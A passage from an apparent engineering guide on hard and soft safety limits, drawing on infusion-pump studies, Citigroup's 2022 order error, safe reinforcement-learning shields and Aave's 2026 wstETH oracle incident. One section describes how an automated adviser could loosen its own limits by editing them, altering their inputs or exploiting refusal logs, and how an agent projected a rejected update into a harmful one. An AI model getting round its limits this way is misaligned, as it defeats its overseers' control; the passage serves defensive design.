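The considerations can conflict, and the choice is hardest when the harm is severe and exceptions are common. One solution is to pair a soft limit with a hard limit further out, as in the first two rows. Another is a hard limit that the user can pass only by involving a second person. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let a clinician continue only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

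### A rule for comparing the costs

Hard and soft limits can be compared by their expected loss per proposal that breaks the limit. Let *q* be the share of these proposals that are errors, *p* the probability that a user overrides a soft limit's warning on an error, and *H* the loss from an error that passes. Assume for now that users override every warning on a legitimate proposal, and that doing so causes no loss. The expected loss under a soft limit is then *q* × *p* × *H*.

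A hard limit stops all the errors but also blocks the legitimate proposals, which make up a share of 1 − *q*. If each blocked legitimate proposal costs *B*, the hard limit costs (1 − *q*) × *B*. The hard limit is therefore better when

*q* × *p* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

If *q* = 0.02, *p* = 0.6 and *B* = 5, then out of 1,000 proposals that break the limit, 20 are errors and 980 are legitimate. Users let 12 of the errors through.

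| Cost of a passed error, *H* | Soft limit, per 1,000 proposals | Hard limit, per 1,000 proposals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 × 1,000 = 12,000 | 980 × 5 = 4,900 | Hard |
| 100 | 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 980 × 5 = 4,900 | Soft |

The two choices are equally good when *H* is about 408. The result is also sensitive to *q*, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare. With *H* at 1,000, the hard limit is better only if more than about 0.8% of the limit-breaking proposals are errors.

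*H* has to be an average that includes rare disasters. If one passed error in a hundred costs 100,000 and the others cost nothing, *H* is 1,000, but an estimate based on the log from a year without a disaster would be zero.

Some users abandon a legitimate proposal when they see a warning, so a soft limit, like a hard one, loses some legitimate proposals. If a user does this with probability *r*, the right-hand side of the rule becomes (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) × *B*, which favours the hard limit slightly more.

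*B* varies widely, even within medicine. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports that a hard stop reduced unnecessary tests for a gut infection, with no reported harm from delayed tests. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

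A quick exception route lowers *B*. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called about 3% of the blocked orders, and the scheme saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time. Some of the other 97% may have been useful tests that doctors gave up to avoid the call.

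### Hard limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps provide some of the best data on what people do at each kind of limit. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65,680 entries from April 2013 to May 2014 at five hospitals in one network that added upper hard limits for vasopressors.

| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
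|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 19,377 | 46,303 |
| Entries that caused an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Effective alerts, the researchers' measure of errors prevented, rose from about 11 to 15 per 1,000 entries. The fall in the average excess suggests that the hard limits stopped some of the largest overdoses. Before the change, the standard deviation of the excess was 380%, twice the average, so a few enormous entries probably account for much of that average.

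The study has no comparison group, so other changes in those hospitals could have contributed. The fall in the alert rate suggests that something else did, because a new hard limit does not by itself stop nurses from entering doses above the soft limit, though they may have become more careful once the pump could block a dose. The main measure also favours hard limits by design, because nobody can override an alert at a hard limit. It does not show how many of the blocked doses were errors, or whether any patient fared better.

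The newest large study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The pumps had hard limits, soft limits and a soft step bound, which warned the user when a new rate differed from the current one by more than a set percentage.

| Kind of limit | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden | Share of all reprogrammed infusions |
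|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Soft step bound | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

The hard limits produced the fewest alerts but most of the changes, again partly by definition, because the researchers counted every attempt to pass a hard limit as a reprogrammed infusion. The data date from 2014 to 2020 and all come from one make of pump, and all the researchers worked for its manufacturer, Baxter. They had no information on whether the overrides were appropriate.

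Nurses who override 97.8% of warnings may still be catching every error. Let *q* be the share of warnings that flag real errors, and *p* the share of those that users override. If users override every warning on a legitimate proposal, the share of warnings they do not override is *q* × (1 − *p*), which here is 2.2%. That fits users who catch every error (*q* = 2.2%, *p* = 0), but it also fits *q* = 5.5% with *p* = 0.6, or *q* = 22% with *p* = 0.9. A hard limit would prevent no additional errors in the first case and many in the last. The override logs would look the same in all three cases, so someone has to examine a sample of the alerts and judge which were errors.

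Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) did this on a small scale in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. Over three years in one intensive care unit for newborns, the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some by a factor of 7 to 29. The researchers reviewed 20 of the blocks and judged 15 to be true discrepancies, which gives *q* = 0.75. With the earlier values of *p* and *B*, the hard limit is then better whenever the loss from a passed error is more than about 2.8. With only 20 cases reviewed, the true share could be just half, which would raise that threshold to about 8.

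Nurses overrode 79% of the unit's alerts at the soft maximum, where many of the doses were only 20 to 50% too high. An entry far beyond normal use is more likely to be a mistake than one just beyond it, so *q* is higher at a distant limit. This supports placing a soft limit near normal use and a hard limit well beyond it.

The other five blocks seem to have come from nurses who programmed a high rate to fill the tubing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. Adding "fill the tubing" to the list of permitted actions, with its own limits and only when no patient is connected, would be a safer remedy than raising the maximum dose.

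### Too many warnings, and ways around them

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading warnings after many irrelevant ones. It raises *p*, which can change the result of the cost rule. In the worked example, where *H* is 300, a soft limit is better when *p* is 0.6, but a hard limit is better once fatigue raises *p* above about 0.82. Because users learn to dismiss warnings in general, adding a soft limit of little value may also make useful ones less effective.

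A few cases can produce most of the warnings. In Melton and colleagues' study, one patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in one month, including all 415 for one painkiller. Once a clinician has confirmed that a patient needs an unusual dose, repeating the warning adds little. A better system would record a temporary limit for that patient and warn again only if a dose fell outside it.

Moving a soft limit outwards also reduces warnings. If this stopped warnings for half of the legitimate proposals in the worked example and none of the errors, *q* would rise from 2% to 3.9%. However, the wider limit would not flag errors between the old value and the new one, so the reviewer has to check past errors as well as past alerts.

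Hard limits cause a different problem, because users who cannot override a limit may avoid the system that enforces it. Most smart pumps have a basic mode that runs without the drug library and its limits. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of data from five units in Bogotá. Hard limits blocked 5,589 attempts, including one to give noradrenaline at 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, 350 times the maximum. But staff ran 34% of infusions in basic mode.

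Nurses also use basic mode for reasons other than blocked doses. In Melton and colleagues' unit, which used it for 13% of infusions, nurses said the library lacked many of the fluids they needed. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital's effort to raise library use from 46% to 75%. Updating the library helped more than any other measure and also reduced alerts most. Keeping limits current may therefore protect patients more than making them stricter. Bypassing the library may also help explain why *Making Healthcare Safer III* (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020) reports mixed results in the literature on whether smart pumps reduce medication errors.

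### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

Citigroup had both hard and soft limits when its London trading company sent a large mistaken order to the markets. A person, not a learned model, caused the error by typing a number into the wrong field, and the trading algorithm that received the order worked as Citigroup expected. The case is relevant to learned advisers because the limits were also meant to stop bad proposals, whatever their source. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms, each published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024).

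A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million as the number of units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks. Similar slips happen on infusion pumps. *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards*, from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, warns of nurses entering a flow rate in the field for the patient's weight.

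The trader did check the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. That price was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

At 08:56, a window opened with 711 alerts in a single list, 65 from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading to the end. A soft limit of $100 million applied to the basket's total value, but its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the value "cannot be found". A final window displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

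The hard limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed the 58 orders that exceeded them and let the rest of the basket continue.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
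| Suspended by the trading system after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold by then, in parts of 283 orders | | $1.4 billion |

No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole. With 349 stocks and a limit of $2 billion on each, a basket could have reached $698 billion without breaking the dollar limit on any order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was $4 billion. That limit was 69 times the size of the intended basket and less than a hundredth of the size of the mistaken one. A limit so far above the normal size would rarely block a legitimate basket, so *B* hardly matters in the cost rule and the case for a hard limit is very strong.

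Both regulators concluded that such a hard limit would have prevented the incident. But the system could not calculate the basket's value that morning, so the soft limit had no value to display. A hard limit would have cancelled the basket only if it treated missing data as a breach, which any hard limit needs to do.

The staff monitoring trading did not catch the error either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader noticed a strange position in another system and cancelled the order. One European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

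The trading system was designed to spread each order over the day instead of selling everything at once, which gave the trader about a quarter of an hour to find the mistake. Without this limit on speed, far more than $1.4 billion could have reached the market.

Citigroup had tested its controls only within each system, never by following an order from the entry screen to the exchange. An end-to-end test with an absurdly large basket could have exposed the missing limit. The PRA and the FCA fined the company a total of about £61.6 million, and BaFin (2024), the German regulator, fined its Frankfurt sister company €12,975,000 for inadequate trading limits and controls.

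Warnings on the same desk had been growing less effective for some time. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate, and logging overrides is useful only if someone reviews them.

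### Who may change a limit, and on what evidence

One of the controls triggered on 2 May suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had set this threshold at 5% in 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident, 26 months later. At 15%, the control suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion. The PRA found that at 5% the control would have significantly reduced the amount sold. Raising the threshold in a crisis may well have been reasonable, but the change needed an end date.

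The PRA also describes a maximum order value in a different system, which produced price quotes for clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed this limit about 985 times without the required approval, including 31 increases. The system evidently let them make the changes, so the hard limit depended on an approval rule that the traders did not know about. Software that enforces a limit should also restrict who can edit it.

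Whoever approves a looser limit should not gain from it. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that users once programmed the maximum dose on infusion pumps themselves, but many systems now have preset limits for each drug. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* recommends a team that includes pharmacists, doctors and nurses. Pharmacists led the effort at the hospital it describes, but the nurses who used the pumps could point out where a limit would disrupt their work.

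Approval also has to be quick enough that people don't work around it. Citigroup's auditors found one requested limit change that the technology staff had not made after six months. Parkview Health, the hospital group in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, accepts requests through an internal form. A drug committee reviews them, and staff test the new library on a training system before sending it to the pumps. Updates typically go out every other month, and about 75% of the pumps have the new version within 72 hours. The rest still use the old limits at that point, so the record has to include which version each pump was running.

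A looser limit needs evidence of how large an error the system can survive, not just accident-free months like Aave's. Reviewers can also try a proposed value on past mistakes, as *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* did for a neonatal unit. In the cooling plant, the record of one change might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Step bound on the water temperature |
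| Change | From 0.5 to 0.7 °C |
| Reason | The water responds too slowly when the load changes in the afternoon |
| Evidence | With a new alarm, the slowest of twelve drills took 25 minutes from the wrong change to its reversal, night shifts included |
| Calculation | At most two wrong changes fit into 25 minutes, for a total of 1.4 °C; the room can tolerate 1.5 °C |
| Requested by | The engineer responsible for energy use |
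| Approved by | The safety engineer, who has no energy target |
| Expiry | After 90 days the value returns to 0.5 °C, unless the safety engineer renews it |
| Confirmation | Someone reads the new value back from the running validation layer |

The last row is included because the limits in the documents can differ from those in the software. Citigroup reviewed its thresholds every year, but in 2021 the reviewers missed one that the inventory recorded incorrectly. A program could compare the approved values with the running ones every night.

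Changing one control can disable another. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff asked to have some duplicate checks removed from the system that routes orders to exchanges. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the check against repeated orders. Nobody noticed for four months, until the system sent about 600 orders per second for a single stock and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. After any change, engineers should confirm that the neighbouring limits still work.

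The plant should let the larger step bound expire when the room is cool, because the look-ahead limit depends on how fast the water can cool. With steps of 0.7 °C, the limit permits water at 8.6 °C when the room is at 26.5 °C. If the step bound then returned to 0.5 °C, the room could reach 27.05 °C before the water had cooled enough.

Tightening a limit in an emergency can follow a shorter procedure if the tighter value cannot itself cause harm. For example, one authorised person could make the change alone, with a review the next day.

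### Why the adviser must not be able to edit its limits

A limit is not hard if the adviser can raise it and then make a proposal it would have blocked. An adviser can learn to do this without any intention to escape control. For example, an adviser trained to save electricity earns more reward when the water is warmer. If it can also raise the temperature ceiling, and training gives it the chance, it will learn to raise the ceiling for the same reason it learns to raise the temperature. An attacker who gains control of the adviser could use the same access deliberately.

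The engineer should store the limits where the adviser's account has no permission to write. Read access is usually harmless and helps the adviser avoid proposals that the validation layer would reject. A software agent that can edit files or run commands needs particular attention, because it may be able to change the limits without using any action labelled "change limit".

An adviser also has indirect write access to a limit if it can change a value used to calculate that limit. The noradrenaline limit in Bogotá was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is 56 micrograms per minute for a patient of 70 kg. An adviser that could change the recorded weight to 140 kg would double the permitted dose without changing the limit itself. The same applies to the room temperature in the cooling plant's look-ahead formula. The validation layer should therefore take such values from a source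 that the adviser cannot alter.

An adviser can also influence its own limits if people accept its refused proposals as evidence for changing them. If the plant's adviser keeps proposing 10.5 °C when the ceiling is 10 °C, the log will fill with refusals, and a manager may take them as a sign that the ceiling is too low. The adviser could equally be badly trained. A request to raise the ceiling should be based on measurements of the room, however many refusals there are.

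## Deciding what happens to a proposal that breaks a limit

The validation layer in the cooling plant cannot pass the proposed 9.2 °C. The step from 8.4 °C is too large, and with the room at 26.5 °C the look-ahead calculation permits at most 8.55 °C. But the chiller still needs a setting for the next 15 minutes, so rejecting the proposal is not enough.

| Response | What happens in the plant | What it requires |
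|---|---|---|
| Refuse and keep the present value | The water stays at 8.4 °C | A present value that is still safe |
| Project | The water goes to the nearest permitted value, 8.55 °C | A sensible measure of "nearest" |
| Replace with a fallback | The water goes to 7.9 °C, the largest permitted step towards colder water | A simple controller that engineers trust |
| Return the reason and ask again | The adviser receives the limit and makes a new proposal | Time, and an adviser that can use the reason |
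| Pass to a person | The operator sees the proposal and the limit, and decides | Someone who answers in time |

The last two responses only postpone the choice, because the plant needs a setting while it waits for the adviser or the operator.

Krasowski and colleagues give formulas for replacement and projection. In the notation of the verified actions described earlier, where *v*(*x*, *a*) = 1 means that action *a* is safe in state *x*, replacement is

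executed action = *a* if *v*(*x*, *a*) = 1, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

The replacement *ψ*(*x*) depends on the state but not on the refused proposal. It can be a fallback controller's output, a permitted action that the program draws at random, or the present value left unchanged. The formula protects the plant only if *ψ*(*x*) is a safe action.

Projection does depend on the proposal:

executed action = the *â* that minimises dist(*a*, *â*), subject to *v*(*x*, *â*) = 1.

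For a single number with a lowest permitted value *L* and a highest *U*, this becomes min(max(*a*, *L*), *U*). In the plant, the step bound sets *L* at 7.9 °C. The look-ahead limit sets *U* at 8.55 °C, because it is lower than the ceilings from the range (10 °C) and the step bound (8.9 °C). Clipping only to the step bound would give 8.9 °C, which is too warm for this room.

The formula can still go wrong. Ordinary rounding would turn 8.55 into 8.6 instead of 8.5, which would put it above the limit. Sometimes no permitted value exists. With the room at 27 °C and the water at 8.4 °C, *L* is 7.9 and *U* is 7.8. The formula then returns 7.8, which breaks the step bound, and gives no error message. The program should therefore check that *L* is no greater than *U* before it clips, and otherwise start the fallback and sound an alarm.

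With several parameters, the engineer also has to decide how to measure distance. If the adviser controlled pump speed as well, the engineer would have to decide whether a 0.5 °C change in water temperature is bigger than a 5% change in pump speed. Actions that are not numbers may have no sensible measure of distance. For example, no permitted action is "nearest" to cancelling a customer's order.

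### Comparing 8.4, 8.55 and 7.9 °C

All three settings are safe for the next interval according to the plant's model, but they leave different amounts of leeway for the proposal after that. The table uses the rounded setting of 8.5 °C for projection. Its last column assumes that the room has warmed as much as the model allows.

| Response | Water | Room after 15 minutes | Settings permitted at the next proposal |
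|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 8.4 °C | 26.6 to 26.8 °C | 7.9 to 8.2 °C |
| Project | 8.5 °C | 26.65 to 26.85 °C | 8.0 to 8.1 °C |
| Fall back | 7.9 °C | 26.35 to 26.55 °C | 7.4 to 8.4 °C |

Projection leaves only two settings, and without the rounding it would leave one, 8.05 °C. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly reduced the set of safe actions to almost nothing. They suggest that future methods project to a point some distance inside the limit instead of onto it.

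Projection is a good response when the adviser is probably right about the direction and a smaller change gives a proportionate share of the benefit. If the room were at 24 °C and the adviser proposed 9.0 °C, the proposal would break only the step bound, and projecting it to 8.9 °C would keep nearly all of the saving.

Clipping a proposal to the limit is a bad response when the proposal is probably an error, because it turns nonsense into the most extreme value the rules permit. The pump entry in Bogotá was 350 times the hard maximum for noradrenaline. A pump that clipped it would have given the patient the maximum dose, which no clinician had chosen. The size of the excess therefore helps distinguish errors from legitimate proposals. A small excess may just reflect an aggressive recommendation, while a huge one suggests a wrong unit or a missing sensor reading.

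A fallback is the best choice when the system is close to an unsafe state or when the model behind the limits may be wrong. In this case, the fallback uses extra electricity to chill the water by another half a degree. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Fisac and colleagues argue that steering away from the unsafe region as fast as possible works better than projection in uncertain real environments.

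Rejecting the proposal and keeping the present value is the simplest response and often the right one, since people have already accepted that value. But it is safe only while the present value is safe. If the plant keeps the water at 8.4 °C and the room warms to 26.8 °C, the look-ahead limit falls to 8.2 °C. Keeping the water at 8.4 °C for another 15 minutes could then take the room to 27.1 °C. The layer must therefore test keeping the present value at every interval, as it would test a proposal, and start the fallback when the test fails. The same applies to a price quote that a bank leaves in place while the market moves.

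### Asking the adviser again

Returning the reason for a refusal works best for software agents, where a reason such as "this ticket is not refundable" may lead to a different plan. It is less useful for the plant, where an adviser that resubmits 8.9, then 8.7, then 8.5 °C is only finding by trial and error the limit that projection reaches in one step. A deterministic model that receives the same data again will also make the same proposal again, so the reason has to be among its inputs.

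Some designs can replace a refused proposal without querying the adviser again. Krasowski and colleagues describe a shield by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the plant's adviser submitted 9.2, 8.9 and 8.3 °C in that order, the layer would choose 8.3 °C. A design by Shao and colleagues samples new actions near the refused one and uses the closest safe sample, or a fallback if none is safe.

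Any scheme that lets the adviser try again after a rejection needs a limit on attempts and a deadline. Otherwise, an adviser that keeps making bad proposals delays the fallback, and an attacker who controls the adviser can use the reasons given for rejections to work out the rules.

### The benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

The best-known comparison of these responses is a benchmark that Krasowski and colleagues first posted in 2022. In one task, agents had to balance a pendulum upright, and in the other they had to hold a drone steady at one point despite random disturbances. The researchers tested five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and trained each configuration ten times.

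On the drone task, replacement meant substituting a random safe action. Averaged over the algorithms, agents with replacement earned more reward than agents with projection or masking, and replacement altered a smaller share of proposals than projection did. When a penalty was added for each intervention, agents with replacement or projection did better than the average of the agents trained without any safeguard.

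Projection also needed a fallback of its own, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation program without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on. They found that replacing the proposal with a fallback and applying a penalty was simple to implement and among the best-performing methods.

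This evidence concerns small tasks and agents that are still learning. Random safe actions help such an agent by making it try actions it might have ignored. In a plant whose adviser has finished learning, nobody would want the layer to pick a random temperature between 7.9 and 8.5 °C. Krasowski and colleagues also mention a 2023 energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a fallback performed better than random replacement. They say it is unclear how much the choice of replacement matters in more complex tasks. For a finished adviser, the consequences in the previous table are therefore a better guide than the benchmark's ranking.

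In November 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* still cited replacement as the best performer in recent benchmarking, but the citation adds no new evidence for the ranking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) is more useful because it gives a theoretical reason why projection is hard for agents to learn from.

### What an adviser learns from an altered action

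The theoretical reason is *action aliasing*. Suppose the plant's adviser is still learning, and the highest permitted setting is 8.5 °C. Proposals of 8.6, 9.2 and 10 °C all lead to water at 8.5 °C, and so to the same room temperature, electricity bill and reward. The adviser therefore can't learn from the reward that 8.6 °C was nearly right and 10 °C was far off. Above the limit, changing the proposal does not change the executed action, so the slope that the learning algorithm would follow is zero.

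If the system moves each proposal that breaks a limit to the nearest allowed point, a whole region of two-parameter proposals can become the same action. For example, if the water may be no warmer than 8.5 °C and the pumps no slower than 60%, every proposal with both warmer water and slower pumps becomes 8.5 °C and 60%, a corner of the allowed region. Beyond a straight edge, all the proposals on the same line perpendicular to the edge become one action.

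A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the executed action restores the lost information. At 10 points per degree, the three proposals above would lose 1, 7 and 15 points, so the adviser would lose less by moving towards 8.5 °C. A constant penalty provides less information, since 8.6 and 10 °C lose the same amount, but Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty improved results. They also warn that penalties may need careful tuning in other settings, because an agent can earn reward in ways the designer did not intend.

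Altering proposals also changes how often each action is tried. Suppose the adviser proposes each of the eleven settings from 7.9 to 8.9 °C equally often, and the layer refuses the top four. If refused proposals are projected to the nearest permitted setting, the plant runs at 8.5 °C in 5 of 11 cases and at each of the other six permitted settings in 1 of 11. If they are replaced with a fallback of 7.9 °C, that setting is used in 5 of 11 cases instead. If they are replaced with a permitted setting chosen uniformly at random, each permitted setting is used in one of seven cases.

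The next decision is what to store as training data. If the adviser proposed 9.2 °C but the plant ran at 8.5 °C, the program can store the proposal with the reward that followed, the proposal with a penalty, the executed action, or both the proposal and the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues tried all four. Storing the executed action helped agents with projection but hurt agents with replacement. They suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the stored action is often one the agent would hardly ever choose. That matters for an algorithm such as PPO, which is designed to train on data from its current policy. They recommend the penalty where possible, and executed actions only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour.

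The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the part of an agent that estimates how good an action is, on the executed action and not only the proposed one. The benchmark suggests that this is sound for some algorithms and harmful for others.

The plant's log needs separate fields for the proposed action and the executed action, even if the adviser does not learn in service, because somebody will probably retrain it on that log one day. Suppose the adviser proposes water at 9.2 °C, but the plant runs at 8.5 °C instead. The model predicts a room temperature of about 26.75 °C with water at 8.5 °C, and 27.1 °C with water at 9.2 °C. If the log contains only "proposed 9.2 °C, room at 26.75 °C", the retrained adviser will learn that 9.2 °C was safe.

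### Values that belong together

When a proposal contains several values, the layer can easily make it dangerous by correcting them one at a time.

Suppose a pump delivers a drug at 2 milligrams per millilitre and 5 millilitres an hour, which is 10 milligrams an hour. The pharmacy switches to a bag at half the strength, so an adviser proposes 1 milligram per millilitre and 10 millilitres an hour, which leaves the dose unchanged. If the validation layer accepts the new strength but clips the flow to 7.5 millilitres an hour, each value is within its limits, but the patient receives only 7.5 milligrams an hour.

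Moving both values the same fraction of the way does not preserve the dose either. Halfway between the old and new settings, the pump would be set to 1.5 milligrams per millilitre and 7.5 millilitres an hour, a nominal dose of 11.25 milligrams an hour. The bag also holds either the old concentration or the new one, so a halfway concentration setting would match neither.

The layer should therefore treat linked values as one action, accepting or rejecting them together, and should also test the quantity they jointly determine, here the dose. If it corrects one value, it must recalculate the others and test the whole new set from the beginning. The software that carries out the change must also apply the whole set at once, so that a failure partway through cannot leave a mix of new and old values.

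### The wstETH liquidations of 10 March 2026

Aave's price cap for wstETH depended on two linked values, and an automated update corrected only one of them.

The token wstETH represents staked ether, and its value in a related token, stETH, rises slowly as staking rewards accumulate. Aave uses this exchange rate to value wstETH as collateral. If an attacker could inflate the rate, they could borrow against value that did not exist. A component called CAPO, short for Correlated Asset Price Oracle, therefore puts a ceiling on the rate:

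cap = stored ratio + growth per second × (time now − stored timestamp)

The stored ratio and timestamp record what the rate was on a certain date. The cap rises from that rate at the fastest plausible speed, and Aave uses the cap whenever the actual rate is higher.

On 10 March, an agent operated by Chaos Labs sent its first update to this component. According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), the vote that authorised the agent had taken effect about two hours earlier. The agent was meant to replace an old observation with the rate from seven days before. The figures below come mostly from Chaos Labs' own *Post-Mortem*.

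| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ratio | | 1.1572 |
| Intended ratio, from seven days earlier | | 1.2282 |
| Rise needed | 1.2282 / 1.1572 − 1 | 6.1% |
| Largest ratio that the 3% step bound allowed | 1.1572 × 1.03 | 1.1919 |
| Growth allowance for seven days | | about 0.0020 |
| Resulting cap | 1.1919 + 0.0020 | 1.1939 |
| Actual rate, after a week's growth of about 0.06% | 1.2282 × 1.0006 | about 1.2289 |
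| Error in the rate that Aave used | 1 − 1.1939 / 1.2289 | about 2.85% |

The step bound permitted a rise of 3% every three days. Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700K in liquidations* (2026), which draws on posts by Chaos Labs' co-founder Omer Goldberg, reports that the contract first rejected the full update. The agent then projected the ratio: it queried the contract for the largest acceptable value and submitted that. But no such bound applied to the timestamp, which moved to seven days earlier. Together, the new values set the worth of wstETH a week earlier at 1.1919 stETH, when it had actually been 1.2282.

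The rest happened within two minutes. At 11:46 UTC, the price that Aave used for wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, while the price of ether did not move. A borrower's health factor falls in proportion to the price of the collateral, so a factor of 1.02 fell to about 0.99. Loans whose factor had been below 1.0288 could now be liquidated. They were in Aave's special mode for closely related assets, where borrowers keep very thin margins.

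LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations by 11:48, affecting 34 accounts and about 10,938 wstETH. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) gives their value as about $26 million, LlamaRisk counted $26.6 million of repaid debt, and the figures from Chaos Labs' dashboard in Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* add up to $26.9 million.

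The borrowers lost much less, because the liquidators also repaid the borrowers' debts. LlamaRisk put the loss at $1.03 million. About $761,000 was extra collateral that liquidators received because Aave valued it too low, and $267,000 was the usual liquidation bonus. The liquidations did not leave Aave with any unpaid loans.

Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 that it had paused the agent's updates. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs corrected the price through the Risk Steward at 15:53, a little over four hours after the error. Chaos Labs' quick reaction limited further exposure, but the liquidations were over long before anyone could have intervened, so only a check before the update could have helped.

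Refusing both values would have prevented the liquidations, because the cap based on the old observation from early 2024 had risen well above the actual rate by March 2026. On Polygon, another blockchain, the same stored ratio was still in use at the end of April, and LlamaRisk (2026) calculated a cap of 1.4036 there, 13.8% above the rate. The cap on Ethereum was probably about as far above the rate before the update.

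A loose cap is still risky, though. For another token, sUSDe, LlamaRisk found a cap 52% above the rate after 458 days without an update. An attacker who inflated the rate could have borrowed heavily against the difference. So "refuse and keep" was right for a day or a week, but the cap became less useful with each month it continued.

The agent could also have kept the smaller ratio of 1.1919 and used an older timestamp. The ratio needs to grow by roughly 0.038 to reach the intended cap of about 1.2302, which takes about 19 weeks at 0.0020 a week. The timestamp should therefore have been about 130 days old instead of seven. Aave's contracts accept timestamps up to 180 days old.

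### Two accounts of the cause

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree about the mechanism but disagree about what was at fault. The *Post-Mortem* attributes the incident to the contract's different constraints on the two values, and concludes that neither CAPO nor the agent's design was flawed. Replying in the *Post-Mortem* discussion, Chaos Labs called the incident an integration gap between the agent and the contract, and accepted responsibility as the operator. It added that the 3% bound had to suit every asset with such a cap. The bound is generous for wstETH in normal use, because wstETH gains 0.06 to 0.08% a week. It became an obstacle only because nobody had updated the ratio for over a year.

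LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a response in the same discussion, places the cause in the agent. The 3% limit was a known and fixed property of the contract, and the agent's job was to produce updates that worked within it. LlamaRisk adds that the failure was entirely reproducible. A trial run of the update on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed it, and so would a comparison of the new cap with the current rate. That comparison is a single line:

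stored ratio + growth allowance ≥ current rate

With the agent's values, the left side is 1.1939 and the right side about 1.2289.

LlamaRisk's account seems stronger on who could most easily have prevented the harm. The agent had been notified that its first value was too large, and its designers had programmed it to respond by sending the largest permitted ratio with the original timestamp. However, LlamaRisk is not neutral, since it was asking for a larger role in approving updates. The contract was also partly at fault. Its checks, as LlamaRisk listed them in April, limit the age of the timestamp and stop the stored ratio from exceeding the current rate, but none tests the cap that the ratio and timestamp together produce.

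Chaos Labs argued against one possible repair, a circuit breaker that pauses liquidations when the rate drops unexpectedly. Its reason was that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price. This is a reasonable objection to a breaker that is always active, but it applies much less to a test that runs only when somebody changes the stored values. An attacker who inflated the rate at that moment could make a good update fail the test, but the old values would then stay in place until people had reviewed the update.

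### Promised and completed remedies

| Remedy | Put forward by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
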